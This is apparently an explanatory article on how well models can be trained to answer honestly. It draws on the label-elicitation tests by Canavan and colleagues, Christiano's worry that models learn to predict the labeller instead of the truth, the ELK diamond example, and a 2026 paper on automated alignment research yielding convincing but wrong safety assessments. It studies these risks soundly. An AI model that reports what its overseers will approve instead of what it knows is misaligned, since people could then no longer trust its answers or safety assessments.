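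The methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. When Canavan and colleagues added a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when the text had extra punctuation, and less than two when its tense was changed. Canavan and colleagues think the remark lowered accuracy more because it stood out more to the model.

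Another test used a prompt about whether political statements were true. Almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The only exceptions were combinations of several probes built with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data. In a test with a prompt about whether online comments were sexually explicit, the labels from all but one method matched toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. The exception was a prompting method that repeatedly reused the model's own labels as examples. No method was reliable across all the tests.

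One of the combined methods minimised a weighted sum of a supervised loss on the easy task and an unsupervised loss on the target task, much like joint training on coarse and fine labels. This and other combinations helped only sometimes.

Easy labels did transfer well in one case. The probes had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on commands that were all or nearly all safe. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe that had learned from comparing numbers scored 0.87, where 0.5 is chance, and no other method exceeded 0.75. The same approach scored only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

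The researchers found these failures because they had the right answers. A developer using the same methods on work that nobody can judge wouldn't have those answers and might not notice the failure. If experts can judge some of the work, even 100 careful labels would be enough to distinguish a method that is right 85 per cent of the time from one that is right 60 per cent. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong methods or any that fine-tune the model, so those may do better.

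### Predicting the labeller instead of the truth

Paul Christiano raised a more general objection in 2021, in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. A developer might train a model on questions that people can answer reliably, hoping that it will then answer harder questions honestly. The model could instead learn to predict what a person would answer. Both policies do well in training, but they give different answers to questions that people get wrong.

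Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two situations in which identical camera images show a diamond on a pedestal, but in the second the diamond is actually gone. When asked whether the diamond is still there, a model that predicts people's answers will answer yes both times, while a model that reports its own information about the diamond will answer no in the second situation.

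Label errors make training more likely to produce a model that predicts the labeller instead of answering honestly. If people make predictable mistakes on 5 per cent of a million questions, an honest model will fail to match 50,000 labels, while a model that predicts the labeller can match them all and have a lower loss. More labels of the same kind strengthen this pressure. A model may also need to predict people for other reasons, and it can then reuse what it has learned about them for this purpose.

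This makes coarse labels more dangerous than fine ones, because they contain more mistakes that a model can learn to predict. Separate heads offer some protection. Checking the fine head against the teacher's marks also reveals whether it is only predicting the quick readers' labels, because it will then be wrong wherever the teacher caught something they missed. But this check can't distinguish a head that judges essays well from one that predicts the teacher's marks.

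Christiano explored a related design with one head that predicts people's answers and another that answers honestly. The training data would include cases where a slower, more thorough labelling process had caught the quick labeller's mistakes. Those cases would rule out predicting the quick labeller, but the model could still learn to predict the thorough process. The design relied on that being harder to learn than answering honestly. Evan Hubinger, who had worked on the proposal with Christiano, described numerous problems with it, and ways to fix some of them, in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*.

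Optimists reply that answering questions as well as possible is simpler to learn than simulating a person, so models will tend to learn it in training. Christiano says a large share of optimistic machine-learning researchers expect some strategy like this to work for sufficiently capable models, while many alignment researchers doubt it.

The experiments partly support both sides. In one example from Somerstep and colleagues, GPT-3.5 failed a simple request for rhymes after training on the pirate answers, though it had handled the request before. This looks like copying the teacher's low quality. Rewriting the labels avoided the John Wayne mistake, so the right method could draw out the original model's knowledge. In the tests by Canavan and colleagues, a character's agreement did damage, which also fits the objection, since another person's opinion is close to what a labeller might say.

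### Safety research as a hard case

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) applies these worries to the plan of having AI agents research how to make more advanced AI safe. It argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Much of the research has no clear standard of success, and human judgement is systematically flawed on some of it. Training agents on human approval would then select for the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch.

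They also worry about how to combine evidence. Suppose ten studies support the claim that a system is safe, each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and the system is dangerous only if all ten are wrong. If their errors are independent, the risk is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the risk is at least 5 per cent. As with biased quick ratings, adding more evidence of the same kind doesn't remove an error that all of it shares.

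One reply is that scientists are often wrong too, and later work corrects them. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for most fields, but point out that people might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Another reply is that training models on many tasks with checkable answers will improve their judgement on tasks without them, as models' progress in writing might suggest. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can judge writing fairly well, so models could have learned it directly from human feedback.

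A more promising reply is that flawed judgement can still be useful if people can improve it. Reviewers may be able to divide a safety assessment into parts that are each easier to judge, and people in the 2022 experiment benefited even from an unreliable assistant. Bowkis and colleagues agree that dividing the work helps when the parts are easier, but they doubt that existing methods can combine the answers when the uncertainties are correlated. Whether the parts of safety research are easy enough to judge remains an open question.

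One proposal is to run experiments on tasks that specialists can judge and non-specialists can't. The same design would suit coarse labels. Researchers could train a model on non-specialists' quick ratings and a few assisted reviews, and use specialists' verdicts only to test the result. This would measure how far coarse signals can help people oversee work beyond their own expertise, but only for work that some specialist can judge.
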